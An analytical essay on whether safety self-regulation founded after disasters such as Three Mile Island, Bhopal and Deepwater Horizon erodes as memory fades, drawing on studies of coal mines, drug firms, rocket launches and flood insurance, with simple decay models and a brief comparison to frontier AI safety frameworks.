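# Fading memory of disaster and the durability of industry self-regulation

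## Self-regulation founded after a disaster, and the claim that it fades

Industry self-regulation means that companies set safety rules for themselves and enforce them on one another, with or without a government regulator behind them. Some of the best-known examples began in the months or years after a catastrophe. Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and offshore drillers each built a new safety programme after an accident that put the future of their whole industry in doubt. Such an accident is called the programme's founding disaster. Ever since these programmes began, there has been concern that the will to run them came from the accident and may fade as it recedes into the past.

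### The founding disasters

On 28 March 1979 a cooling malfunction and mistakes by the operators melted part of the core of Unit 2 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, nobody was hurt, and the gas that escaped gave local residents no detectable dose above background. President Carter's inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, nonetheless told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate one another's plants. William Lee, its chairman, explained the motive to the government's regulators three months later, in a meeting that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980) transcribes. It had become clear in April and May of 1979, he said, that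 the companies needed a way to help each other focus on safety, which until then they had equated with obeying regulations. (The American Academy puts INPO's creation two weeks after the accident, which fits the first discussions better than the founding.)

Seven years later, in late April 1986, a test at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine ended in a power surge and an explosion that released huge amounts of radioactive material. Western operators could fairly say that their reactors were built differently, but they also saw that an accident at one plant hurt every other. On 15 May 1989, in Moscow, the world's nuclear operators created the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to maximise the safety and reliability of nuclear plants worldwide. WANO runs peer reviews, the first at Paks in Hungary in 1992, and now has more than 125 members with over 460 reactors between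 them. It modelled many of its programmes on INPO, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*.

The chemical industry's disaster was at Bhopal, India, where methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in December 1984. The gas reached more than 500,000 people, of whom an estimated 8,000 died within two weeks, according to *History of Responsible Care® Canada*, the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's account of its own programme. In January 1985 the Canadian producers voted to make a set of safety and environmental principles, named Responsible Care, compulsory for every member. American producers adopted the programme in 1988, according to the American Chemistry Council, or in October 1989, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The American association intended it to improve members' environmental and safety performance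 and thereby improve the public's opinion of them.

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing eleven workers and releasing more than 200 million gallons of oil (AP, *Houston To Be Home To Center For Offshore Safety*). The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, responded in 2011 by setting up the Center for Offshore Safety to improve safety in offshore operations. *Petroleum industry to create Center for Offshore Safety*, published by ISHN, reports that the center was to use outside certifiers for its audits, but that API placed it under its own standards and certification arm. The presidential Oil Spill Commission had recommended a safety institute separate from API, because API was also the industry's principal lobbyist (*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's January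 2011 report).

Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI systems have published safety rules known as frontier safety frameworks. In its framework, a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks only partly resemble INPO or Responsible Care, because each company writes and applies its own and no common body oversees them. A larger difference is that no disaster preceded them. The first frameworks addressed harms that had not yet happened, so if self-regulation gets its strength from the memory of an accident, they started without it.

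### The claim as an argument

The Oil Spill Commission thought that nuclear power and deepwater drilling shared a tendency to grow complacent "in the absence of major accidents". It had an example from the oil industry's own past. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and the industry promised large sums for research into responding to spills, some of it through a new nonprofit body, the Marine Spill Response Corporation. The Commission wrote that these commitments "were soon forgotten as memories dimmed". Put as an argument, the worry runs like this:

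1. The disaster raised safety effort above what ordinary incentives would have produced.
2. That effect shrinks as the accident recedes.
3. The arrangement rests on that effect and on nothing more lasting.

Therefore the arrangement weakens.

A little notation helps to show how much work each premise does. Let the safety effort *t* years after the disaster be

$$E(t) = b + d\,m(t) + s(t)$$

Here *b* is the effort that ordinary incentives such as fines, lawsuits and lost output would produce anyway. The extra effort just after the disaster is *d*, and *m(t)* is the share of it that memory still sustains, which starts at 1. The last term, *s(t)*, is any support the arrangement has gained over time that would remain even if everyone forgot the disaster, such as a legal duty or a condition in an insurance contract. In these terms, premise 1 is that *d* is greater than zero, premise 2 is that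 *m(t)* falls, and premise 3 is that *s(t)* is zero and stays there.

If all of that is true, effort falls back towards *b*, though not to zero, and on this argument the fall could take three years or forty. The argument fails if *s(t)* grows about as fast as memory fades. INPO's founders seem to have wanted this kind of growing support from the start. Lee told the regulators in March 1980 that utilities would eventually need INPO's certification to be eligible for a new insurance scheme, which would pay for replacement power after an accident. Most of the disagreement about fading is over the empirical question of whether such supports took hold, and in which industries.

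Even where self-regulation has declined, the decline does not prove that forgetting caused it. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, a critical account of the "rise and fall" of American nuclear safety culture, traces the fall to the 1990s, when a Republican Congress targeted the stricter regulation that had followed the accident. By that account, outside pressure on the companies weakened. Fading memory may have made it easier for politicians to act, but that claim needs separate evidence.

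Premise 1 is in dispute because industries that have had disasters also differ from other industries in other ways. Nash, who surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations, observed that such codes have emerged only in industries that citizens and government regard as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. That distrust could produce self-regulation with or without a disaster. The American chemical industry was widely distrusted. King and Lenox report that favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, a decline that began well before Bhopal.

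The Canadian dates also fit poorly with the usual story. CIAC's *Our History* dates the first signatures on the statement of principles to 1983 and its publication to February 1984, ten months before the gas leak at Bhopal. By the time the association's board met in emergency session, 96 per cent of members had signed. Bhopal led the association to make the pledge compulsory, which was an important change, but the voluntary pledge already existed. In 1979, however, a train carrying chlorine and other chemicals had derailed at Mississauga, Ontario, and the authorities had evacuated about 240,000 people. CIAC counts the derailment as a wake-up call, so one could treat it as the founding disaster instead of Bhopal.

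A better check on premise 1 would compare these programmes with self-regulation that no accident had prompted. The Oil Spill Commission describes two candidates. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, and four years later its chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities that had opposed federal rules on coal ash followed a voluntary plan instead, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Both cases suggest that self-regulation without a founding disaster is weak, but the Oil Spill Commission chose them as cautionary examples, and a fair sample would also include any successes. It is reasonable to believe that disasters raise effort, but nobody has cleanly measured how much of the effort in any of these industries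 came from the disaster.

### What exactly erodes

Erosion here means a weakening over time of the rules, their enforcement or the conduct they govern that is not justified by a fall in the danger. People who call a safety programme eroded can be referring to quite different things, five of which need to be distinguished because each can weaken while the others do not.

1. The body may cease to exist, or its members may leave. This is the easiest change to observe and probably the least informative. The Marine Spill Response Corporation survived, but the Oil Spill Commission used it as the example of a body that an industry creates after a spill and then underfunds until it stops innovating.

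2. The text of the rules may soften. Industry officials told the Commission that API's proposed standards had come less and less to reflect best practice and more and more a "lowest common denominator" that almost every operator could meet. API kept issuing standards all the while. Text can also grow without telling anyone much about safety: the Canadian chemical codes have since 2019 taken in engagement with Indigenous communities and then diversity and inclusion, and neither addition bears on whether a pressure valve works.

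3. Enforcement may lapse while the text stays strict. The American chemical association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored Responsible Care. When King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled anyone for this.

4. Daily conduct may slip under rules that nobody has touched. After three accidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, British inspectors concluded that the company's policies set high expectations which its sites did not consistently meet. At BP's refinery in Texas City the company set out to cut the budget by 25 per cent in 1999 and by another 25 per cent in 2005, though much of the equipment was in disrepair. An explosion there in March 2005 killed 15 people.

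5. The risk of an accident may rise or fall for reasons of its own. A crew that worked exactly as carefully in 2009 as its predecessors had twenty years earlier could still have been in more danger, because drilling had moved into deeper water and federal rules had not caught up with it. Better equipment works the other way and can hide careless habits for years.

A finding about one of these is weak evidence about the rest. Showing that INPO still exists, still has a large budget and still visits every plant gives some evidence about the body and its enforcement, but very little about what operators do on a night shift.

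### Relaxation, capture and weak starts

Some loosening of precautions is justified. Some of the work done after an accident, such as replacing a faulty valve design or rebuilding a control room, needs doing only once, and spending ought to drop when it is finished. Anyone who measures from the peak year will therefore find decline nearly everywhere. Having fewer rules can even improve safety. The American Academy notes that before 1979 the rulebook for American reactors was so prescriptive that operators sometimes wrongly believed a plant must be safe if it met the formal requirements. Loosening a precaution counts as relaxation rather than erosion if the people who did it could point to a reason why the danger had fallen. A run of years without an accident is a poor reason, as the arithmetic further on shows.

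Capture by commercial interests is a different process from fading memory, although the results can look the same. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) defines regulatory capture as companies' manipulation of their regulators to put the companies' interests ahead of the public's. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Retired officials took jobs in the companies, and company experts moved into government posts. The head of one Japanese inquiry concluded that the industry had managed to avoid absorbing the lessons of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which would mean that it had little to forget.

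In self-regulation, the regulated companies own the regulator from the start, so "capture" has to mean that the commercial side of the business overrules the safety side, which can happen in the first year. Capture should depend on the money at stake and the movement of staff, whereas weakening through forgetting should increase with the years since the accident and reverse when another one happens. The two can also reinforce each other, because companies face pressure to cut costs every year, and that pressure presumably meets less resistance once the managers who lived through the accident have retired.

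Some self-regulation was weak from the start and had little strength to lose, as was the American version of Responsible Care as King and Lenox describe it. Its codes required companies to adopt certain management practices but let them set their own targets, so a firm could in principle meet the requirement for ongoing waste reduction by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress once a year, and the programme did not require any outside check. A board member of the association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox point out that without penalties, bad performers can join to disguise their poor performance, and any member can adopt the programme formally without doing the work.

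WANO has a milder form of the same problem. The American Academy judges that it lacks real authority and so mostly shares information. The National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* objected to how API had set up the Center for Offshore Safety. It revived the Oil Spill Commission's call for an independent body and suggested that the Center could become one if it were separated from API.

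Showing that a programme has eroded takes two measurements, made in the same way at different dates. If a critic finds a programme powerless in its twentieth year, but nobody recorded how it worked in its second, the finding fits a weak start just as well as it fits fading memory. The remedies also differ, because a reminder of the disaster might revive a programme that has decayed but would do little for one whose members never gave it any powers.

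### Why accident counts cannot settle the matter

Counting accidents is hardly any use for finding out whether safety has eroded when the accidents are the disasters people care most about, because these happen too rarely to show a reliable trend.

Take a fleet of 95 reactors, about the size of the American one, and assume one severe accident per 10,000 reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.) In a decade the fleet accumulates 950 reactor-years, so the expected number of severe accidents is 950 ÷ 10,000, or 0.095. If accidents strike independently at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none at all is

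$$e^{-0.095} \approx 0.91$$

Now suppose that safety has eroded so badly that the risk has tripled. The expected number rises to 0.285, and the probability of a clean decade becomes

$$e^{-0.285} \approx 0.75$$

So the industry would probably go ten years without a severe accident in either case. Someone who started the decade believing there was a 50 per cent chance that the risk had tripled should still put that chance at about 45 per cent after ten years without an accident. Even if the risk had risen tenfold, there would be a 39 per cent chance of a clean record. If the risk had tripled, the fleet would have to run for about 105 years before the probability of a clean record fell below 5 per cent.

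An accident would be stronger evidence than a decade without one, though still weaker than one might expect. The chance of at least one accident in the decade is about 9 per cent at the original risk and 25 per cent at triple the risk, so an accident would raise the probability that the risk had tripled from 50 to roughly 73 per cent. All these figures assume a particular accident rate and that the reactors do not share a hidden flaw. If the assumed rate were lower, a decade without an accident would be even weaker evidence.

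Investigators therefore look at things that happen more often. The first is the precursor, an event or defect that could have led to a serious accident but did not. The Oil Spill Commission counted 79 losses of well control reported by companies drilling in the Gulf of Mexico between 1996 and 2009, or between five and six a year. If that rate tripled, the change would stand out within a year or two.

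But someone has to recognise a precursor and tell others about it. According to the American Academy, the relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island was of a type that had failed eleven other times, and the industry had not shared that experience. Events at Soviet plants in 1975 and 1983 had likewise exposed the design problems behind Chernobyl, but the people who received the information essentially ignored it. The number of reports makes precursors harder to recognise, since a single American plant can log more than 100 problems a day, most of them of low safety significance, according to the National Research Council. A fall in that number may mean fewer problems or fewer people willing to report them.

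Another risk is counting the wrong thing. BP announced in its review of 2009 that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999, a period that includes the Texas City explosion. A record of slips and sprains measures occupational safety. It is a poor guide to process safety, which covers explosions and depends on equipment, design and maintenance.

Inspection findings have the advantage of coming from someone outside the site, but they depend on how hard the inspector looks and what the rules count as a violation. If inspectors and companies grow lax together, findings fall while conduct gets worse, which looks like progress. The federal rules for the Deepwater Horizon had no meaningful requirements for testing the cement in a well and did not cover the negative-pressure test, a basic check that oil and gas are not leaking in. An inspector could therefore have found the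 rig in full compliance on two of the points that mattered most. Companies can also deceive regulators. TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, admitted to falsifying reports to its regulator in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998.

Audits go further than inspections by examining how a company manages danger and how its staff think about it. They can detect problems before any equipment fails, but they rely on documents, interviews and the auditor's judgement. Reviewers surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March 2010, about five weeks before the blowout, and rated the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. That overall rating did not reflect other findings from the same survey. About 46 per cent of the crew members surveyed felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and the reviewers thought it highly likely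 that front-line crews did not know all the hazards they faced.

Outsiders also have trouble getting the results of audits that an industry runs for itself. INPO gives the results of its plant assessments to utility chief executives and site managers and lets the industry's mutual insurer see the ratings, but it does not publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the ratings with the condition of the plants to check whether INPO's reviewers are more lenient than they were in 1990.

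## How quickly the memory of a disaster fades

Premise 2 is that the extra effort a disaster produces shrinks over time. Nobody seems to have measured this in an industry's self-regulatory body. Researchers have measured it in coal mines, drug companies, rocket programmes and flooded towns, where records show what people did in the years after something went wrong. Most found that the effect faded. Their estimates of how long this took range from about five years to about fifty, though some of that spread comes from differences in what they counted and how finely.

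### Individuals, organisations and the public

A person's memory of a disaster can be inaccurate and still last for decades. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, reviewed psychological research which found that people's memories of the September 11 attacks became inconsistent within a year, but that memories that carry strong emotion can last a lifetime. An operator who was in the control room at Three Mile Island in 1979 presumably never forgot the accident, but will have retired by now.

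Organisational memory is what an organisation retains of past events in its people, procedures, training and equipment. When people leave, they take some of it with them. Annual staff turnover in American coal mining was 37 per cent, according to Brigham Young University. At that rate, if every miner were equally likely to leave, 40 per cent of those present at an accident would still be there two years later, and 10 per cent after five years. The real figures are probably higher, because the same junior jobs tend to turn over repeatedly while some experienced miners stay for decades.

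An organisation can also forget while keeping its staff. Polidoro's *Never Again… Until Next Time* lists changes of structure, culture and leadership among the causes of forgetting, alongside turnover and complacency. A reorganisation can break up the only team that knew why the company did things a certain way. Vinit Desai, a management researcher, observed in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) that managers may respond to a failure by firing people or replacing the entire workforce. This removes the people who know most about what went wrong.

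A written procedure can stay in force long after its writers have left and everyone has forgotten the reason for it. Suppose a plant requires two workers to check that a valve is open, because a lone worker once left it shut. Thirty years later the rule is still in the manual. A manager looking for savings sees that the plant pays two people to check a valve that has been open every time, and nobody on the site can tell him that it was once left shut. Equipment is less vulnerable to forgetting, since a redesigned valve keeps working whether or not anyone remembers why the company replaced the old one.

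Knowing how to be safe also differs from caring enough to do it. A drilling company may know exactly how to test a well but gradually stop bothering to. Research on "knowledge depreciation", the idea that old experience helps current performance less than recent experience does, grew out of manufacturing. Argote, Beckman and Epple wrote about the persistence of learning in industrial settings in 1990, and Benkard wrote about learning and forgetting in aircraft production in 2000. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, simulate a company in which knowledge and attention are separate quantities that can both decline. Premise 2 is mostly about attention, since an industry could keep all its technical lessons from an accident and still lose the will to spend money on them.

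The public's memory matters because much of the pressure on a company comes from outside it. *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* (Becker's Hospital Review) summarises Polidoro's view that this pressure eases as the media and the public move on and new products or cost cuts come to seem more urgent. Public attention may also be local from the start. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) found that attention to American mine disasters was concentrated near the affected mine. Members of a national industry body may therefore feel very different amounts of pressure after the same accident.

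### Drug companies after a serious error

Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler tested the idea that organisations learn from disasters and then forget in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015). They started with the American space agency NASA. The space shuttle Challenger exploded soon after take-off on 28 January 1986, and seventeen years later, on 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia disintegrated on re-entry. In 2002, a piece of insulating foam had come off the shuttle Atlantis during launch, the same kind of event that later destroyed Columbia. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, NASA investigated the Atlantis incident only minimally because the mission had succeeded. After Columbia, investigators went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes.

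The three researchers built a theory from the two shuttle accidents. A serious error pushes an organisation towards safety and away from its other aims, such as efficiency or innovation. As the error's effect on safety weakens, the organisation returns to those other aims, which eventually leads to another error and starts the cycle again. In this theory, the same organisation learns from its mistakes at some times and fails to at others, whereas earlier researchers had tended to ask which of the two an organisation does.

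They then tested the theory on every company that introduced a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1997 and 2004. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* reports a sample of 146 companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error in that period. An error counted as serious if a company withdrew a drug for safety reasons, the FDA refused to approve a new drug, or a drug's label gained a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind. The researchers measured a company's focus on innovation by its patent applications, and its focus on safety by drug testing and scientific articles connected to new clinical trials.

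After a serious error, patent applications fell significantly and the safety measures rose. Both effects then weakened. Because the data cover only eight years, the weakening seems to take years rather than decades, but the data do not provide a half-life that one could apply elsewhere.

This pattern could also arise without any forgetting. A company whose drug the FDA has refused may need more trials to get it approved. It runs the trials, publishes the results and stops because the work is finished. Its safety measures would rise and then return to normal rather than erode, and its patent applications might dip meanwhile if the trials took up the money. The best evidence against this reading is the researchers' report that the revived activities led to further errors, which should not happen if the companies had merely completed a repair. Even so, the numbers of trials and articles measure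 only activity, and a company can run many trials badly.

Polidoro also draws a stronger conclusion, that organisations cannot focus equally on safety and on other goals. UT Austin News quotes him as saying that not one data point in the sample supported the opposite view. Some evidence from the nuclear industry counts against his conclusion. Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Hausman, which found that restructuring American electricity markets allowed nuclear plants to run more safely and more efficiently. If safety and efficiency can improve together, a company does not have to alternate between them.

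The drug results are hard to apply to an industry body for several reasons. A drug company's safety staff compete for money with its laboratories. A body like INPO has no products to develop, so it cannot turn its attention back to them, but its members can, and it depends on them for money and cooperation. Most members of an industry body also never had the accident. A third of the drug companies had a serious error within eight years, so a company that had relaxed might soon be reminded by its own experience, while a nuclear operator can go a whole career without such a reminder.

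### Coal mines and rocket launches

Accident records measure safety more directly than patents and articles do. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, used them to test whether American coal mines became safer after a fatal accident. BYU, where he taught, reports that the data covered 938 fatal accidents at 20,864 mines between 1983 and 2006. A fatal accident made another one at the same mine about 85 per cent less likely over the next two years. This effect then began to fade, and by about five years after the accident the risk was back to normal. A minor accident cut the risk of a fatal one by 7 per cent for one year.

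People can cite this study as proof that organisations learn from disaster, but it is also some of the best evidence that they forget. Madsen had expected the learning to last longer. He suggested that staff turnover might explain the fading, but acknowledged that his data could not settle the cause. Turnover fits the timing only loosely. If miners leave at a steady rate, protection that depended on their memories should weaken from the first month, but the mines apparently stayed much safer for two years before the effect began to fade.

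The 85 per cent figure probably also rests on a small number of accidents. Madsen calculates that an average mine has a fatal accident once every 250 years. Following mines for two years after each of 938 accidents gives 1,876 mine-years, which at the average rate would include about seven or eight more fatal accidents. An 85 per cent reduction would leave one. The real numbers would be higher, since mines that have had a fatal accident are presumably larger or more dangerous than average, but the 85 per cent figure is still unlikely to be precise.

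Madsen found a much smaller effect on the rest of the industry. A fatal accident at one mine made a fatal accident at any other American mine about 2.5 to 3 per cent less likely. The effect strengthened three or four years later, probably because of tighter regulation, and then tapered off. Memory alone would not produce this delay. The delayed effect looks more like the earlier term *s(t)*, the support that builds up after a disaster and does not depend on remembering it, although here that support eventually weakened too.

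Later research on coal mines agrees with Madsen only in part. Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied American underground mines from 2000 to 2014 and separated disasters, which they defined as accidents with five or more deaths, from single deaths. In the second year after a disaster, the fatality rate at other mines in the same state was 83 per cent lower, relative to the average, and less severe accidents were 17 per cent lower. A single death had a weaker effect at the mine where it happened. Less severe accidents fell by 14 per cent, but the researchers found no significant change in severe ones, even though government inspections of the mine rose by 23 per cent in the second year. The lack of a significant change in severe accidents is hard to reconcile with an 85 per cent reduction in fatal accidents. However, the periods and methods differ, and severe accidents may have been too rare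 for the researchers to detect a change. A related study, *Fatalities and Disasters in Coal Mining* (2014), found no significant effect of a disaster on mines nationwide.

The research by Gowrisankaran and colleagues also suggests a reason for safety effort to fall that is unrelated to memory. Productivity in the affected states fell by 11 per cent in the second year after a disaster. The researchers valued each life saved at $6.5 million and concluded that the lost output cost about 2.7 times as much as the extra safety was worth. Mine owners face that cost whether or not one accepts putting a price on lives. An owner who remembered the disaster perfectly could still decide after a few years that the extra care was too expensive. This would still count as erosion because the danger would not have fallen, and reminding him of the disaster might not reverse it.

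The longest-lasting learning in this research comes from rockets. Madsen and Desai (2010) examined more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. According to strategy+business, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from a failure one year later, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from a success. If the rate of loss stayed constant, knowledge from failures would have a half-life of

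$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.89} \approx 5.9 \text{ years}$$

and knowledge from successes a half-life of less than eight months. After ten years, about 31 per cent of the knowledge from a failure would remain. So even the more durable kind of learning would mostly be gone within a decade unless new failures added to it.

The method behind results like these is open to serious doubt. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* reports that the standard statistical approach found strong, significant learning in simulated data where no organisation had learned anything. Suppose, for example, that many operators each launch twice, every launch has an even chance of success, and nobody learns. An operator whose first launch failed can only do the same or better on its second, while one whose first launch succeeded can only do the same or worse. Comparing each operator with its own past will therefore show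 improvement after failure and decline after success, even though no operator's chance of success has changed.

The same paper cites Madsen and Desai's launch study as an example of research that found learning from failure. It applied improved methods to data on liver transplants and found no direct evidence of such learning. Rocket operators probably did learn something from their explosions, but this result makes the 89 per cent figure uncertain, because estimating how much they forgot depends on estimating correctly how much they learned. A similar bias could have inflated the effect that Madsen found in coal mines, though it would not so easily explain why that effect disappeared after five years.

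### Flood insurance and flooded villages

Flood insurance shows more clearly how public concern fades. American homeowners decide each year whether to buy it. The federal government sets the price, which does not go up for a household after a flood, so price cannot explain a jump in sales. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) compared flooded communities before and after 643 large regional floods between 1990 and 2007, allowing for yearly changes that affected a whole state.

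In the year of a flood, the number of insurance policies per person rose by 8 per cent. It peaked the following year at 9 per cent above the pre-flood level (109 policies in a town that had 100 before the flood), then declined steadily. After nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. When another flood hit the same community, the same rise and decline followed. The whole country had only 5.5 million policies in 2007, which suggests that most people without insurance did not buy it even after a flood.

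Insurance also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded community and lasted six years. Local stations in an affected market carried three times as many flood stories as usual. Within a television market, distance from the flood made no difference. Most companies in an industry likewise hear about a founding disaster rather than experience it. If they behave at all like these homeowners, their response will be weaker than that of the company that had the accident, and may not last as long.

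Gallagher's evidence on why the effect faded is mixed. Insurance fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed close to its higher level in shrinking ones, which would fit with newcomers not having heard about the flood. But counties with high rates of migration did not differ significantly from counties with low rates. He also could not tell whether a policy lapsed because its owner had moved away or because the same owner had stopped worrying. He did show that homeowners were not using the full flood record. Most communities had decades of flood history, so one more flood added little information about the risk, and people who considered that history would not have reacted so strongly or relaxed so soon.

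Fanta and colleagues looked for the same pattern over a much longer period, using data on 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries in and around the Vltava river region, in what is now the Czech Republic. The region had seven extreme floods in that time. For each flood, they measured how high new settlements stood above the nearest watercourse, and compared those founded in the 25 years before it with those founded in the first and second 25 years after it. People built higher up in the first generation after a flood, but by the second, new settlements were back at about the pre-flood height, and no further trend appeared in the third and fourth generations. The researchers concluded that flood memory depends on living witnesses.

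That conclusion may be right, but the data also fit much faster forgetting. With 25-year periods, nobody could tell whether the effect faded within ten years. If the tendency to build higher halved every five years, its average over the first 25 years would be 28 per cent of its starting strength, against less than 1 per cent over the next 25. This would look like a careful generation followed by a careless one, although most of the care would have gone while the witnesses were still alive.

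Two of the other results are hard to reconcile with an explanation based on memory. Settlements outside the Vltava region, which the researchers used as a control group, moved uphill after the floods even more than those within it. The share of new settlements in actual flood zones also did not change significantly after the floods. The researchers suggest that people knew they should build higher but did not know where the flood zone ended. They also allow that founders may have remembered the floods and decided that being close to water was worth the risk. The coal mines present the same difficulty, since people who had forgotten a danger would behave much like people who remembered it but thought the precautions were not worth taking.

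### A simple model of fading

All these findings fit a curve that starts high after the disaster and falls towards some lower level. A simple version is

$$E(t) = F + (A - F) \times 2^{-t/h}$$

Here *E(t)* is safety effort, as before, *A* is its starting level, and *F* is the level that would remain without any memory of the disaster. In the earlier notation, *F* combines ordinary incentives with whatever lasting support the arrangement has, and *A − F* is the extra effort at the start that depends on memory. The half-life, *h*, is the time this extra effort takes to fall by half. The simulation by Liu and Triantis assumes a similar decline. Between errors, attention falls at a rate proportional to what is left, which gives the same curve with *F* at zero.

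If effort starts at 100 and memory has a half-life of five years, two half-lives pass in ten years, leaving a quarter of the part that depends on memory. In an industry where *F* is 20, effort is then 20 + 80 ÷ 4 = 40. In one where *F* is 60, it is 60 + 40 ÷ 4 = 70. The second industry is making 75% more effort than the first, although people in both have forgotten at the same rate.

The table continues both cases and adds an industry that has the lower *F* but forgets half as fast.

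| Years since the disaster | *F* = 20, *h* = 5 | *F* = 60, *h* = 5 | *F* = 20, *h* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 60 | 80 | 77 |
| 10 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| 20 | 25 | 63 | 40 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 | 25 |

Doubling the half-life helps a good deal in the first twenty years and much less after that. Over forty years the outcome depends almost entirely on *F*, and therefore on the laws, insurers and other institutions that maintain it. In this model, remembrance can slow the decline but cannot change the level at which the decline stops.

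These numbers are illustrative. No study has estimated *h* for a self-regulatory body, and the units of "effort" are arbitrary. Five years is at least plausible, since the rocket study implies a half-life of about six years and flood insurance lost roughly half its gain in about five. Memory apparently faded faster in the coal mines. But none of these cases is an association of companies with its own staff, budget and inspectors, and memory might fade much more slowly in such a body than in a household or a mine.

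The curve is also too smooth. Madsen's mines stayed safer for two years before the protection began to fade, and his industry-wide effect grew before it shrank. Gallagher's homeowners returned to the top of the curve each time their town flooded again. Memory may also fade at more than one speed. Fanta and colleagues distinguish the living memory of witnesses from the more distant memory people get from books, which presumably lasts longer. Suppose that half of an industry's extra effort comes from people talking about the accident, with a half-life of two years, and half from training and written records, with a half-life of twenty. After two years, 72 per cent of the extra effort would remain. Someone who assumed a single half-life would then predict that 19 per cent would remain after ten years, but the true figure would be 37 per cent. The rapid early decline would make the arrangement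 look less durable than it was.

The same early fall in effort can also lead to very different long-run levels. Suppose an industry's effort has fallen from 100 to 80 five years after its disaster. That fall would fit either a half-life of five years and an *F* of 60, or a half-life of about twelve years and an *F* of 20. After ten years, effort would be at 70 in the first case and 65 in the second, a gap that few audits could detect. After forty years, it would be at 60 in the first case and 28 in the second.

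## Complacency: how years without an accident weaken precautions

Precautions can also weaken while everyone still remembers the disaster. Suppose an operator at a nuclear plant can describe the accident at Three Mile Island in detail. Her own plant has run for thirty years without serious trouble, so she concludes that such an accident could not happen there and sees less reason than she once did to check her plant's valves. Reminding her of the accident would probably do little good, since she has not forgotten it.

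Complacency is more confidence in safety than the evidence supports, usually after a long period without accidents. A manager who feels safer because the plant has replaced a dangerous valve is not complacent, since the evidence supports that confidence. Drift is a gradual move towards less safe practice through small steps that each seem acceptable at the time. Either can occur without the other, because complacency is a belief and drift is a change in conduct. A tired crew may skip steps without thinking the plant is any safer, and an overconfident crew may follow every rule because an inspector is watching.

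Forgetting comes largely from turnover among staff and management, as NASA's *Lessons Learned From Challenger* (1988) also warned, so it should cause carelessness mainly among newcomers. Complacency should affect veterans at least as much, since they have lived through more years without an accident. A close call should remind people who have forgotten the danger, but complacent people may take it as further proof that the plant can survive anything.

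### How success leads to thinner margins

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, described a process they called fine-tuning. Engineers give a new system a generous safety margin because they do not know exactly what it will have to withstand. When the system works, managers, who answer for costs and deadlines, ask whether it needs so much margin, and each success makes the margin harder to defend. Someone trims it, and the system works again. Everyone now thinks success is more likely, although the smaller margin has made it less likely. Starbuck and Milliken concluded that fine-tuning continues until a serious failure occurs.

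NASA had launched the space shuttle 24 times without a failure before it lost Challenger. *System Effects*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, reports that the presidential commission on the accident thought this record had strengthened the agency's belief that the shuttle was ready for routine service. The record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked, because even if every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38 per cent chance of 24 successes in a row.

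Fine-tuning could also reduce safety more than forgetting would. In the earlier model of fading memory, effort stops falling at *F*, the level that laws, insurers and other incentives maintain. Fine-tuning has no obvious stopping point, because each success with a thinner margin seems to justify the next cut. Regulators and insurers might stop it, but only if they notice the cuts and are not reassured by the same record of success.

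Vaughan gave a more detailed account in her 1996 study of the decision to launch Challenger. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people repeatedly judge a departure from the design to be safe and come to accept it as normal. She later worked for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, whose *Report Volume I* (2003) traces, step by step, the same pattern before the loss of Columbia.

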